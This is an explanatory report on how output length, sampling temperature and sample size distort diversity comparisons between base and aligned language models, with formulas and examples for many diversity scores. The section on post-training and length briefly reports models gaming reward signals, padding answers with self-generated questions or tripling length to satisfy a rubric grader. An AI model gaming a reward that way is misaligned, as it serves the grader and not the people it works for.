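# How output length, sampling temperature and sample size distort diversity comparisons between base and aligned language models

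## What a diversity comparison measures and which settings it depends on

A language model's output diversity is how much the texts it writes differ from one another. It matters to anyone who asks a model for more than one answer, such as a writer who wants ten plot ideas or an engineer who samples sixteen solutions to a math problem and keeps the most common result. A diversity comparison measures this variation in two models, usually a base model and its aligned counterpart.

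A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of documents. An aligned model is the same model after post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Post-training can include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It can also include preference optimization, most commonly direct preference optimization (DPO), which shifts probability toward the answer a judge preferred from a pair. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-graded answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the grader has learned from human preferences.

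Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through post-training. Their measure of variation in meaning, where 0 means identical outputs, averaged 0.32 for the base model. It averaged 0.12 for Think, an aligned version that reasons in writing before it answers, and 0.11 for Instruct, which answers directly. A drop like this could reflect the models or the way they were measured, so interpreting it requires knowing how the scores were produced.

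### From prompt to score

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the network assigns a number, the logit $z_i$, to each token $i$ in its vocabulary. The decoder, the routine that picks tokens, turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At temperature $T=1$, the decoder samples from the distribution that the model learned (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). Higher temperatures flatten that distribution and lower ones sharpen it. At $T=0$, the decoder always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding). Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Nucleus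 sampling with $p=0.9$ at $T=1$ drops the third token and rescales the other two to 0.67 and 0.33.

The decoder draws a token, appends it and repeats until it draws a stop token or reaches a length limit. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) describes this process as a tree in which every finished answer is a path from the root to a leaf. Because the stop token is one of the branches at every step, an answer's length is random, as its content is, and post-training changes both.

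Measuring diversity starts with choosing prompts. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) chose requests with many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle" or "List a capital city in Africa". Prompts like these often yield short outputs with little room to vary, so *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) adds real chat requests and film synopses for the model to extend.

The same weights can give very different results under different decoding methods. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) had the open model OLMo continue short text fragments and measured the share of two-word sequences that were distinct. The share was 0.276 under greedy decoding, 0.516 under nucleus sampling and 0.558 under plain sampling.

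The experimenter then draws K independent outputs per prompt, because a single output reveals little about a distribution. One practitioner interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) had recruited two people to run prompts hundreds of times by hand in ChatGPT, looking for rare behavior. Published comparisons use far fewer outputs. Zhang and colleagues drew 10 per prompt, and Karouzos and colleagues drew 16. The choice of K matters because some scores rise or fall with it even when the model stays the same.

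Most experimenters clean the outputs before scoring them. A base model may answer a question and then continue with a new question, as a web page might. *GENIE* (2026), a measure of novelty, cuts off incoherent or irrelevant text and written-out reasoning, then discards outputs below a coherence threshold. Karouzos and colleagues likewise removed the Think model's reasoning, so their scores describe only final answers. Cleaning can easily remove more text from one model's outputs than from the other's, and it changes length as well as content.

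### Four families of score

Suppose a model gives three answers when asked for an African capital: "Cairo is one", "Cairo is one" and "Try Nairobi". Suppose also that the similarity measure gives 1 to identical answers and 0 to answers that name different cities.

| Family | What it computes | Result for the three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio score | Different words, or n-word sequences, divided by the total | 5 different words out of 8: 0.63 |
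| Pairwise score | Mean distance over all pairs of outputs | Distances of 0, 1 and 1: 0.67 |
| Effective number | How many equally common, wholly different outputs would give the same score | 1.89 |
| Count of distinct clusters | How many groups of equivalent outputs there are | 2 |

A ratio score is called the type-token ratio when it counts single words and Distinct-n when it counts n-word sequences. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) calls the latter Unique-n. Ratio scores fall when two outputs share words and also when one output repeats itself.

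A pairwise score needs a distance between two texts. The usual choice starts from embeddings, lists of numbers $e_i$ that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For K outputs the score is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j).$$

Self-BLEU instead measures how much word sequences overlap between texts, so a high value means low diversity. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) also classes it as a pairwise score.

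The Vendi score is the effective number that most of this literature uses. It starts from the table of similarities between all K outputs, divides every entry by K and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_r$, which add up to one:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_r \lambda_r \log \lambda_r\Big)$$

The Vendi score of K outputs is 1 when they are all identical and K when they are all unrelated. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prefers it to mean distance because it reflects how many distinct ideas a set contains. For example, if four outputs form two pairs of duplicates, with nothing in common between the pairs, the mean distance is 0.67 and the Vendi score is 2. If each output is instead at a distance of 0.67 from every other, the mean distance is the same but the Vendi score is 3.46. The score also depends on the embedding model, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem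 Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses the same one for all the systems it compares.

Counting clusters requires a rule for when two outputs are the same. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as a different answer. They trained a classifier to apply this rule, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of held-out pairs. By the classifier's labels, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct answers out of 10 per prompt, and the small Gemma 2 2B gave 5.66. A cluster count does not reflect how common each cluster is. For example, nine answers of "Cairo" and one of "Nairobi" make two clusters but an effective number of 1.38.

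The families can give opposite results. On short stories, Karouzos and colleagues found that the mean pairwise distance fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think, while a length-adjusted ratio score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. They conclude that aligned models use varied wording to say the same thing. That may well be right, but a base model that repeats phrases within each story would also get a low ratio score, and that repetition would hardly affect the distance between stories.

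### Per-prompt and across-prompt diversity

Any of these scores can describe variation among the outputs for one prompt or variation among outputs written for different prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, gave both versions a definition. Let $O_i$ be the set of K outputs for prompt $i$, and let $D$ be any diversity score. Then, for N prompts,

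$$\text{per-prompt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-prompt} = D\big(\{\text{first output of each } O_i\}\big).$$

A model that tailors its answer to each prompt but repeats that answer every time it gets the same prompt has no per-prompt diversity and high across-prompt diversity. Low across-prompt diversity points to a different fault, in which the model uses the same style or stock content regardless of the prompt.

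Kirk and colleagues compared summaries from an SFT model and an RLHF model, both of which count as aligned, using 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. On their word-level and embedding scores, the RLHF model was much less diverse per prompt but only slightly less diverse across prompts. Two models can even rank in opposite orders on per-prompt and across-prompt diversity. *ORPO* (2024), which introduces a one-step method of preference training, reports that the small model Phi-2 trained this way varied less per prompt than its DPO counterpart but more across prompts. A study with one output per prompt, such as that of Guo and colleagues, therefore cannot measure how much the answers vary when a user repeats a prompt.

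### Length as a confounder

Confounding occurs when a factor other than the one under study differs between two groups and also affects the outcome. Suppose two models each name Cairo half the time and Nairobi the other half, but one outputs only the city and the other outputs a full sentence, such as "A capital city in Africa is Cairo". Suppose also that two outputs are drawn from each model, and each pair includes both cities. The shorter outputs contain 2 different words out of 2, a type-token ratio of 1.00, while the longer ones contain 8 out of 14, a ratio of 0.57. The ratios differ even though the models' choice of cities is equally varied, and a cluster count gives 2 for both.

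Cheng and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons of base and fine-tuned models made this mistake, since base models often write shorter responses. Kirk and colleagues raise the same concern about RLHF models, which tend to write longer outputs. But base model outputs can also be the longer ones, because a base model that misses its stopping point can continue to the length limit.

Length is a mediator in such comparisons because post-training changes it, and this makes length harder to correct for. Some of its effect is pure arithmetic, as with the two cities, but a longer story also has room for more events, so two long stories can differ in more ways. An experimenter who removes every effect of length may also remove some real variety.

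Temperature and nucleus sampling settings distort the comparison even when they are equal for both models, because base and aligned models respond to them differently. The sample size K is usually the same within a study but differs between studies, so comparing scores across studies is risky.

### Three questions a comparison may ask

Which of these factors to hold fixed depends on what the comparison is for.

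A user or buyer may want to know how varied a model's output is at its default settings. To measure this, each model should run with its own recommended temperature, nucleus, system prompt and stopping rule, and write at its natural length. Running every model at the same settings measures something else. For example, the recommended settings for the Olmo 3 base model are a temperature of 1.0 and a nucleus of 0.7, but Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at 0.6 and 0.95. The base model's mean pairwise distance was 11% lower on average under those shared settings than under its own.

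A model's narrow default behavior also doesn't show what it can do on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish default behavior from steerability, the ability to adopt a perspective when told to, and point out that neither implies the other. They trained models toward one side of cultural-value disagreements. Measuring both properties showed that the favored side soon dominated responses to neutral prompts and that, with further training, the models also became worse at taking the opposite side when instructed.

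The direct way to measure how varied a model's learned distribution is is to sample at a temperature of 1 with no nucleus cutoff, because product defaults obscure what the model learned in training. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and called it the best case for diversity, since most commercial interfaces default to lower temperatures or nucleus sampling. Even their low counts therefore probably overstate how diverse the products' outputs are.

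Wu and Farnia's comparison of OLMo with its training data shows how much the decoder can add to an apparent loss of diversity. They measured how much continuations vary beyond what their opening words explain, and expressed the result as an effective number. It was 339 for the training text, 297 for OLMo under plain sampling and 219 under greedy decoding. Only the gap between 339 and 297 is evidence about what the model learned. The decoder caused about two thirds of the total gap under greedy decoding.

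A comparison can also measure the spread of the next-token probabilities instead of the diversity of the finished texts. The two measures can disagree. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* treats diversity of token predictions and diversity of generated outputs as separate quantities, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

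Some diversity measures account for quality because varied output can be useless. As Guo and colleagues note, a randomly initialized network could produce token sequences with high lexical diversity. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures "effective semantic diversity", the diversity among outputs that pass a quality threshold. Zhang and colleagues combine diversity and quality in one score. An answer's quality rating, from 1 to 10, counts only if the answer differs from all earlier ones. Later answers have less weight because the simulated user has an 80% chance of asking for each further answer. Of the 20 models they tested, Llama 3.2 1B produced the most distinct answers, 6.74 out of 10, compared with 2.88 for GPT-4o, but its combined score was lower, at 2.81 compared with 3.27.

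Where answers are checkable, the experimenter can measure diversity among the correct answers alone. When Karouzos and colleagues did this, 83% of the diversity loss remained on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, but less than 10% remained on the programming test HumanEval. Most of the variety that post-training removed on HumanEval was therefore among wrong programs. But filtering also leaves the models with different numbers of outputs to score, and an effective number tends to grow with the number of outputs used to compute it. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, the base model kept about 8.5 correct answers out of 16 and Think kept about 15.

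## How each kind of diversity score moves with output length

Most diversity scores change with length, as the type-token ratio did in the example with the two African capitals. They don't all change in the same direction, and for embedding distance the direction depends on the embedding model and the texts.

### Ratio scores and vocabulary growth

Each word that a writer adds to a text raises the total word count by one. It raises the count of different words (types) only if the text does not contain it yet, and that happens less and less often as the text goes on. Heaps' law describes this with a power function. In a text of $N$ words, the number of types is roughly

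$$V(N) = kN^{b},$$

where $k$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the text, and $b$ is less than 1. The law's name comes from a 1978 work by Heaps, but Guiraud and Herdan had reported the pattern earlier, as *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) notes. Some authors therefore call it Herdan's law. Dividing by $N$ gives the type-token ratio:

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{V(N)}{N} = kN^{b-1}$$

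Because $b-1$ is negative, the ratio falls as the text grows. Making a text $m$ times longer multiplies the ratio by $m^{b-1}$, whatever the value of $k$. With $b=0.7$, doubling the length multiplies the ratio by $2^{-0.3}\approx 0.81$, a drop of about 19% due to length alone. For example, if $k=3$, a 100-word text has about 75 types and a ratio of 0.75, while a 200-word text has about 122 types and a ratio of 0.61.

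| Exponent $b$ | Change in the ratio when length doubles | Change when length grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −68% |
| 0.7 | −19% | −50% |
| 0.85 | −10% | −29% |

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) gives 0.4 to 0.7 as the usual range of the exponent $b$, but generated text can exceed it. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) found exponents above 0.70 in medical abstracts written by GPT-Neo, a family of early open models, with vocabulary growing fastest in the smaller models' output. *LLM-Generated Natural Language Meets Scaling Laws* (2024) found similar exponents for human and generated text, including one of about 0.85. It is therefore safer to estimate $b$ from the outputs under study than to assume a value.

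If two models have different exponents, their ranking can depend on length. For example, a model with $k=3$ and $b=0.70$ has a higher ratio than one with $k=2$ and $b=0.78$ up to about 160 words, and a lower ratio beyond that.

The law is only an approximation. With $k=3$ and $b=0.7$, it puts the ratio above 1 for texts shorter than about 39 words, which is impossible. The exponent $b$ also isn't constant. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) cites an analysis of very large texts in which the exponent never rose with length and fell at the largest sizes. The 19% figure is therefore a guide to the size of the problem, but multiplying a published score by it would not correct the score.

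*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) tested whether Distinct scores drop as text gets longer even when word choice stays the same. It used sets of 2,000 sentences at different lengths, some from film subtitles and some from an artificial generator with a fixed distribution over 30,522 tokens. Distinct-1, the type-token ratio of the whole set, fell sharply with length in both cases. Distinct-n usually falls more slowly when n is larger, because a four-word sequence is less likely to recur than a single word.

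Output length can affect scores enough to reverse a conclusion. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026), Gemini and GPT-4o Mini wrote texts in two West African languages, Hausa and Fongbe. Gemini's type-token ratios ran from 0.81 to 0.96 and GPT-4o Mini's from 0.46 to 0.71, a gap the paper calls "largely an artifact of output length". GPT-4o Mini used about 3.5 times as many different words in total, but that comparison isn't fair either, because the number of different words rises with length while the type-token ratio falls.

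### Pooled length

Experimenters often compute Distinct-n on all outputs together. What matters then is the pooled length $C$, the total number of tokens in the set:

$$C = \text{number of prompts} \times K \times \text{mean output length}$$

Longer answers, more samples per prompt and more prompts all increase $C$ and so lower the score. For example, with $b=0.7$, pooling 16 outputs per prompt instead of 10 lowers the ratio by about 13%, even if the model and output length are the same.

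The three factors have somewhat different effects because $b$ depends on what the added text is about. A new prompt brings a new subject and new words, while another answer to the same prompt mostly reuses words from earlier answers. Adding samples from the same prompt therefore probably lowers the ratio faster than adding the same amount of text from new prompts.

Computing the ratio for each output separately and averaging the results removes the effect of $K$ and of the number of prompts, but not the effect of length. The score also no longer reflects differences between outputs, because two identical answers get the same average as two unrelated answers with equally varied wording.

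### Scores based on repeated text

The compression ratio in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* is the size of the joined outputs divided by their size after gzip compression, so a high value means low diversity. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy. A longer text has more earlier material to point to, so the ratio rises with length. The rise levels off because gzip looks back only 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 English words. In a larger pool, two identical answers far apart in the file don't raise the ratio, so the order of the outputs affects the score.

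Self-BLEU is harder to predict because length affects it in two opposite ways. BLEU, the score behind it, measures how many of a text's sequences of one to four words also occur in a reference text. It then multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, which is 1 if the text is at least as long as its reference. If the text has $c$ words and the reference has a larger number $r$, the penalty is

$$\exp(1 - r/c).$$

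A longer reference contains more sequences to match, which raises self-BLEU and makes the outputs look less diverse. But when two answers differ in length, the shorter one scores lower against the longer one. A 50-word answer compared with a 100-word one keeps only 37% of the score it would otherwise get. A model whose answers vary in length can therefore look more diverse than one whose answers are all equally long. This probably favors base models, since Cheng and colleagues found that answer lengths for a given prompt vary less after fine-tuning.

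The strength of the penalty depends on the version of self-BLEU. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) compares each text with all the others at once. BLEU then takes $r$ from the reference closest in length, which usually makes the penalty mild. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares texts in pairs, where the penalty can be severe.

ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the lengths of the texts. This share tends to rise with text length, even between unrelated texts, because longer texts have more ways to line up common words such as "the" and "of". Coin flips show the same pattern. The expected overlap between two random sequences is 50% for one flip each, 56% for two flips, and approaches about 81%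 for very long sequences. Word sequences overlap less because there are far more words than sides of a coin. As with self-BLEU, a large difference in length between two texts limits the score.

Self-repetition counts four-word sequences that recur in other outputs. For an output with $q$ such sequences, the score is

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{q} N_i\Big),$$

where $N_i$ is the number of other outputs that contain sequence $i$. Nothing in this formula divides by length. If all outputs double in length, the sum has twice as many terms, and each sequence has about twice as many places to recur in every other output. When such matches are rare, the sum therefore grows about fourfold and the score rises by about 1.4. In the summaries and articles that *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* examined, self-repetition had the strongest correlation with total words, at 0.90, and self-BLEU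 the weakest, at 0.24.

### Mean distance between embeddings

An embedding has the same number of entries however long the text is, so a pairwise embedding score has no denominator that grows with length. Length can still change the values of those entries. To isolate this effect, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to between 10 and 150 words and computed their mean cosine similarity at each length (*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*).

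The effect of length on mean similarity varied across three embedding models. With DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences, similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, so the mean distance shrank by two thirds even though the comments were the same. BGE was trained for sentence similarity, but its mean similarity still rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

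An effective number computed from these embeddings, such as the Vendi score, would also change with length. If every pair among ten texts had BGE's average similarity for their length, the Vendi score would be 5.9 at 10 words and 4.1 at 150.

Liu and Shu traced the rise in similarity to a direction that all the embeddings share. Under DeBERTa and BGE, longer comments lie closer to this common direction and therefore closer to one another. On answers from the question site Stack Exchange, however, BGE's similarity barely changed with length, and mpnet's fell with length up to about 40 words.

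Even small changes in length can produce a false result. After ChatGPT's release, the average answer grew from 103 to 109 words on one technical Stack Exchange site and from 95 to 110 on another, and DeBERTa similarity jumped on both. When Liu and Shu replaced every answer with a random one of nearly the same length, the jump was at least as large.

Length may not be the only cause. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lengthened texts either by repeating sentences or by joining different ones. Embeddings bunched together much more when the added text changed the subject, probably because an embedding usually averages over all the tokens in a text, which blurs the separate topics. If so, long answers that cover many points will look more alike than equally long answers that stay on one.

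*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no embedding component that tracked text length closely enough to change cosine similarity much. It tested one embedding model and compared texts with shorter or longer versions of themselves, so it does not contradict the results for BGE and DeBERTa.

Studies of generated text mostly suggest that longer outputs get lower diversity scores. Cheng and colleagues found that mean embedding distance generally fell as length increased across 2,400 combinations of prompt, task and model. The relationship was nonlinear and differed between base and fine-tuned models, so a single linear adjustment would not remove it.

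*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reworded prompts to make answers more varied. The longer the answers became, the less embedding diversity tended to rise, with a rank correlation of −0.43. The paper argues that length can't explain the gains, partly because the most successful wording produced answers 26% shorter than usual. But if shorter answers score higher, length could explain part of that gain. Better evidence for the paper's conclusion is that all five rewordings raised diversity, including one that tripled the typical length.

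### Scores that rise with length

*Divergent semantic integration (DSI)* introduces a creativity score with the opposite bias. It measures the distance between the embeddings of every pair of words in a story, so a story that combines distant ideas scores high. The published formula divides the sum of these distances by the number of words. Since the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, a score computed this way would rise almost in proportion to length.

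Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, describe the score as an average over all pairs instead, and note that it still favors longer responses. This is likely because a longer story uses its words in more varied contexts. Even a small bias can matter, because 90% of the stories they scored fell between 0.84 and 0.87. DSI also measures variety within one text, so it can't show whether a model tells the same story every time.

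Other totals rise with length simply because they accumulate over the response. The number of different words goes up each time a word appears for the first time, and the entropy of a whole response is the sum of the uncertainty at each token.

### How post-training changes length

These effects bias a comparison when base and aligned models write answers of different lengths. Cheng and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on four tasks and found that the tuned versions generally wrote more. Base models often treated a prompt as text to continue. When asked for a creative solution to a problem about an overworked student, the Llama base model replied with a single question about what the student should do. Some coding prompts ended with the marker that closes a code block, and base models frequently returned nothing until the experimenters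 removed the marker.

Later stages of post-training can lengthen answers further. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), DPO increased average answer length by 49%. The developers then tried reinforcement learning with a reward model that scored long answers higher, and the trained model began to generate extra questions and answer them. Answers nearly tripled in length in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a grader checked answers against a list of desired points and longer answers tended to cover more points. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), answers to legal and financial questions grew to about 4,900 tokens regardless of which model graded them, but in another training run, answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

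Reinforcement learning on math problems can also shorten answers without such a collapse, as it did in *PocketRL* (2026). The last column of the table below shows how much each change in length would alter a single answer's type-token ratio if $b=0.7$ and nothing else changed.

| Source | Mean length before | Mean length after | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* | 1,388 tokens | 2,064 tokens | −11% |
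| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | 2,086 characters | 5,778 characters | −26% |
| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, legal questions | about 1,900 tokens | about 4,900 tokens | −25% |
| *PocketRL* | about 1,100 tokens | 593 to 673 tokens | +16% to +20% |

The prompt used in training can determine whether a model's answers get longer or shorter. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) trained a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with several prompts. Its answers grew from about 900 tokens to at least 1,400 with one prompt and shrank from about 1,700 to at most 800 with another. Developers also choose length deliberately. *Olmo 3* (2025) considered output length when selecting the final version of its Instruct model.

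Length bias can affect training as well as measurement. Deshpande and colleagues reproduced a method that picks varied responses for preference training. The responses it chose were on average 50 words shorter than the ones it rejected, so a model trained on them may learn to be brief as well as varied.

Base models can also write too much. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, up to 4.3% of a base model's outputs reached the 4,000-token limit, compared with at most 0.12% for the tuned models. Outputs that reach a limit often consist largely of repetition. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), 25 of the 31 responses examined that had reached a 65,536-token limit ended in an exact loop, though these did not come from base models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that severe looping has returned in models trained to reason at length. Models can also repeat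 themselves when they run without the chat format they expect. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of such outputs contained degenerate text, with rates of 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models.

A few long, repetitive outputs can sharply lower a pooled type-token ratio. Suppose 96 answers have 300 tokens each and four run to 4,000 tokens of repetition. Those four contain 36% of all tokens but add almost no new words, so they lower the ratio by about 36%. A ratio score will therefore exaggerate the diversity lost in post-training when the base model stops early, and understate it when the base model runs on.

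### Length effects by score

| Score | As outputs get longer | Apparent diversity | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio, Distinct-n | Falls | Lower | New words and sequences become rarer; more samples or prompts have the same effect in a pooled score |
| Compression ratio | Rises, then levels off | Lower | Gzip finds more earlier text to match, up to 32 kilobytes back |
| Self-BLEU | Usually rises, but falls if lengths differ within pairs | Uncertain, usually lower | Longer references contain more matches, while the brevity penalty lowers the score of shorter texts |
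| ROUGE-L | Usually rises, then levels off | Usually lower | Common words line up in more ways; unequal lengths limit the score |
| Self-repetition | Rises | Lower | The formula adds up matches without dividing by length |
| Mean embedding distance, Vendi score on embeddings | Often falls, but depends on the embedding model and the texts | Uncertain, often lower | Long texts can move toward a shared direction, though they also have room for more real differences |
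| Divergent semantic integration | Rises | Higher | Longer texts contain more word pairs and probably more varied contexts |

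## Length-corrected lexical scores and where they fail

The simplest way to stop a type-token ratio from falling with length is to compute it on the same number of words every time. Three scores from linguistics do this in some form: the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR), HD-D and MTLD. Other scores, such as Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD), use the whole text and change the formula. Kirk and colleagues used EAD to compare SFT and RLHF models, and Karouzos and colleagues used it on Olmo 3.

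### Ratios on a fixed amount of text

MATTR moves a window of $W$ words through the text, one word at a time, and averages the type-token ratios of all the windows. If the text has $N$ words and window $i$ contains $t_i$ different words, then

$$\text{MATTR} = \frac{1}{N-W+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-W+1}\frac{t_i}{W}.$$

This assumes that $W$ words are enough to show how varied the vocabulary is. The window must also be the same size for every text. *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) includes a version whose window is a tenth of the text's length. Longer texts then get longer windows and lower ratios, so the score depends on length again.

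MATTR also gives words unequal weight. In a 100-word text with a 50-word window, the first word appears in only one window, while the two middle words appear in 50 each. In *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*, Bestgen (2025) considers the score excellent for tracking how diversity changes through a fairly long text but questionable as a score for the whole text.

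HD-D is the average type-token ratio of random samples of $n$ words from the text, usually with $n=42$. Nobody has to draw the samples, because the hypergeometric distribution gives the average exactly. If word $i$ occurs $f_i$ times,

$$\text{HD-D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[1-\binom{N-f_i}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that word $i$ appears in the sample at least once. HD-D gives every position equal weight, but it doesn't depend on word order, so shuffling a text doesn't change its score.

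The Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD) fixes a type-token ratio (TTR) and measures how many words a text takes to fall to it. McCarthy and Jarvis (2010), in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D*, tested it against HD-D, Maas and other indices. The computation starts at the first word and updates the TTR after each word. When the TTR drops below 0.72, one factor is complete and the calculation restarts from the next word. Words left over at the end count as a partial factor, equal to $(1-\text{TTR})/(1-0.72)$. The same procedure then runs backward from the last word. If the forward pass gives $a$ factors and the backward pass gives $b$, the score for a text of $N$ words is the average of $N/a$ and $N/b$.

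A score of 80 means that the text runs for about 80 words, on average, before its ratio falls below 0.72.

All three scores have a parameter that someone must choose, whether the window, the sample size or the threshold. In *Measuring lexical diversity in texts*, Bestgen (2024) analyzed three sets of essays by learners of English. Indices that reduce all texts to the same length removed the dependence on text length, but all were sensitive to the parameter that sets that length.

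The choice of window length can decide which model appears more diverse. The two vocabulary curves from the previous section, one with $k=3$ and $b=0.70$ and the other with $k=2$ and $b=0.78$, cross at about 160 words. If every window follows its model's curve, a 50-word window gives the first model a MATTR of 0.93 and the second 0.85. A 500-word window reverses the order, giving the first model 0.47 and the second 0.51.

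### A worked example

The sentence "the cat saw the dog and the dog saw the cat" has 11 words, 5 of them different. With a window of 5, MATTR covers seven windows, which contain 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 4 and 4 different words. The mean is 4, so MATTR is 4/5, or 0.80. EAD and Maas are explained below. The last column shows the scores when the sentence appears twice in a row.

| Score | Once | Twice |
|---|---|---|
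| Type-token ratio | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| MATTR, window of 5 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| HD-D, samples of 5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| MTLD, threshold 0.72 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Maas, natural logarithms (lower means more diverse) | 0.137 | 0.155 |
| EAD, vocabulary of 30,522 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

EAD equals the plain ratio to two decimals, so it corrects almost nothing at this length. The MTLD result shows why short texts are a problem. The same sentence scores 11.0 when read forward, because it contains exactly one factor, and 5.8 when read backward, because it contains 1.89.

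*Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) describes a test by Koizumi on speech from 20 intermediate learners of English. In texts of at least 100 tokens, length affected MTLD less than it affected the type-token ratio. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates chatbots that play patients with depression, accordingly excludes conversations with fewer than 100 patient tokens.

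### Repetition across a long text

When a model repeats a passage once, the second copy adds no new words, so the type-token ratio halves. MATTR hardly changes if the passage is longer than its window, because it counts a word as repeated only when both occurrences are in the same window. With a 50-word window, a model that repeats a 60-word paragraph until it reaches the length limit scores about the same as one that writes the paragraph once, while a model that repeats a ten-word sentence scores at most 0.20. MTLD has the same weakness when the repeated passage is longer than a typical factor.

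This matters a great deal for per-prompt diversity, which concerns repetition between outputs. Suppose a model gives the same 200-word answer ten times and an experimenter joins the answers into one text. With a 50-word window, 77% of the windows lie inside a single copy, so MATTR stays close to its value for one answer. Ten unrelated answers with equally varied wording would score about the same. MATTR therefore reduces the effect of length by leaving out most of the repetition that a per-prompt comparison is meant to detect. Averaging a separate MATTR for each output doesn't help because, as with the plain ratio, each score covers only one output.

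HD-D does better on joined outputs because its sample can include words from any of them. Suppose each answer uses 50 different words four times each. Ten identical answers joined together then have an HD-D of 0.69, and ten with no words in common have an HD-D of 0.97. The gap will be much smaller in real text, since all English answers share words such as "the" and answers to one prompt share a topic.

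Lexical diversity also depends on how evenly a text uses its words. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) treats evenness as one of seven dimensions of lexical diversity, which also include text length and the number of different words. For example, one 100-word text might use 50 different words twice each, while another uses one word 51 times and 49 others once each. Both have a type-token ratio of 0.50, and their Maas and EAD scores are also identical because those formulas use only text length and the number of different words. Their HD-D scores, however, are 0.79 and 0.51.

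### Corrections based on vocabulary growth

Some indices apply a formula to the number of different words $t$ and the total $N$. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) uses two of them. The corrected type-token ratio is

$$\text{CTTR} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{2N}},$$

which assumes that vocabulary grows with the square root of length. If it grows faster, the formula overcorrects. With an exponent of $b=0.7$, doubling the length raises the CTTR by 15%, so longer outputs look more diverse.

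The Maas index is

$$\text{Maas} = \frac{\log N-\log t}{(\log N)^2}.$$

The Maas index stays constant if $\log t = \log N - a(\log N)^2$ for some constant $a$, which describes a vocabulary whose growth slows steadily as the text gets longer. Text that follows the power law with $k=3$ and $b=0.7$ doesn't fit this curve, and its Maas index, in natural logarithms, rises from 0.013 at 100 words to 0.020 at 1,000, so the longer text looks less diverse. Tests on recorded speech have also tended to favor MATTR and MTLD over Maas.

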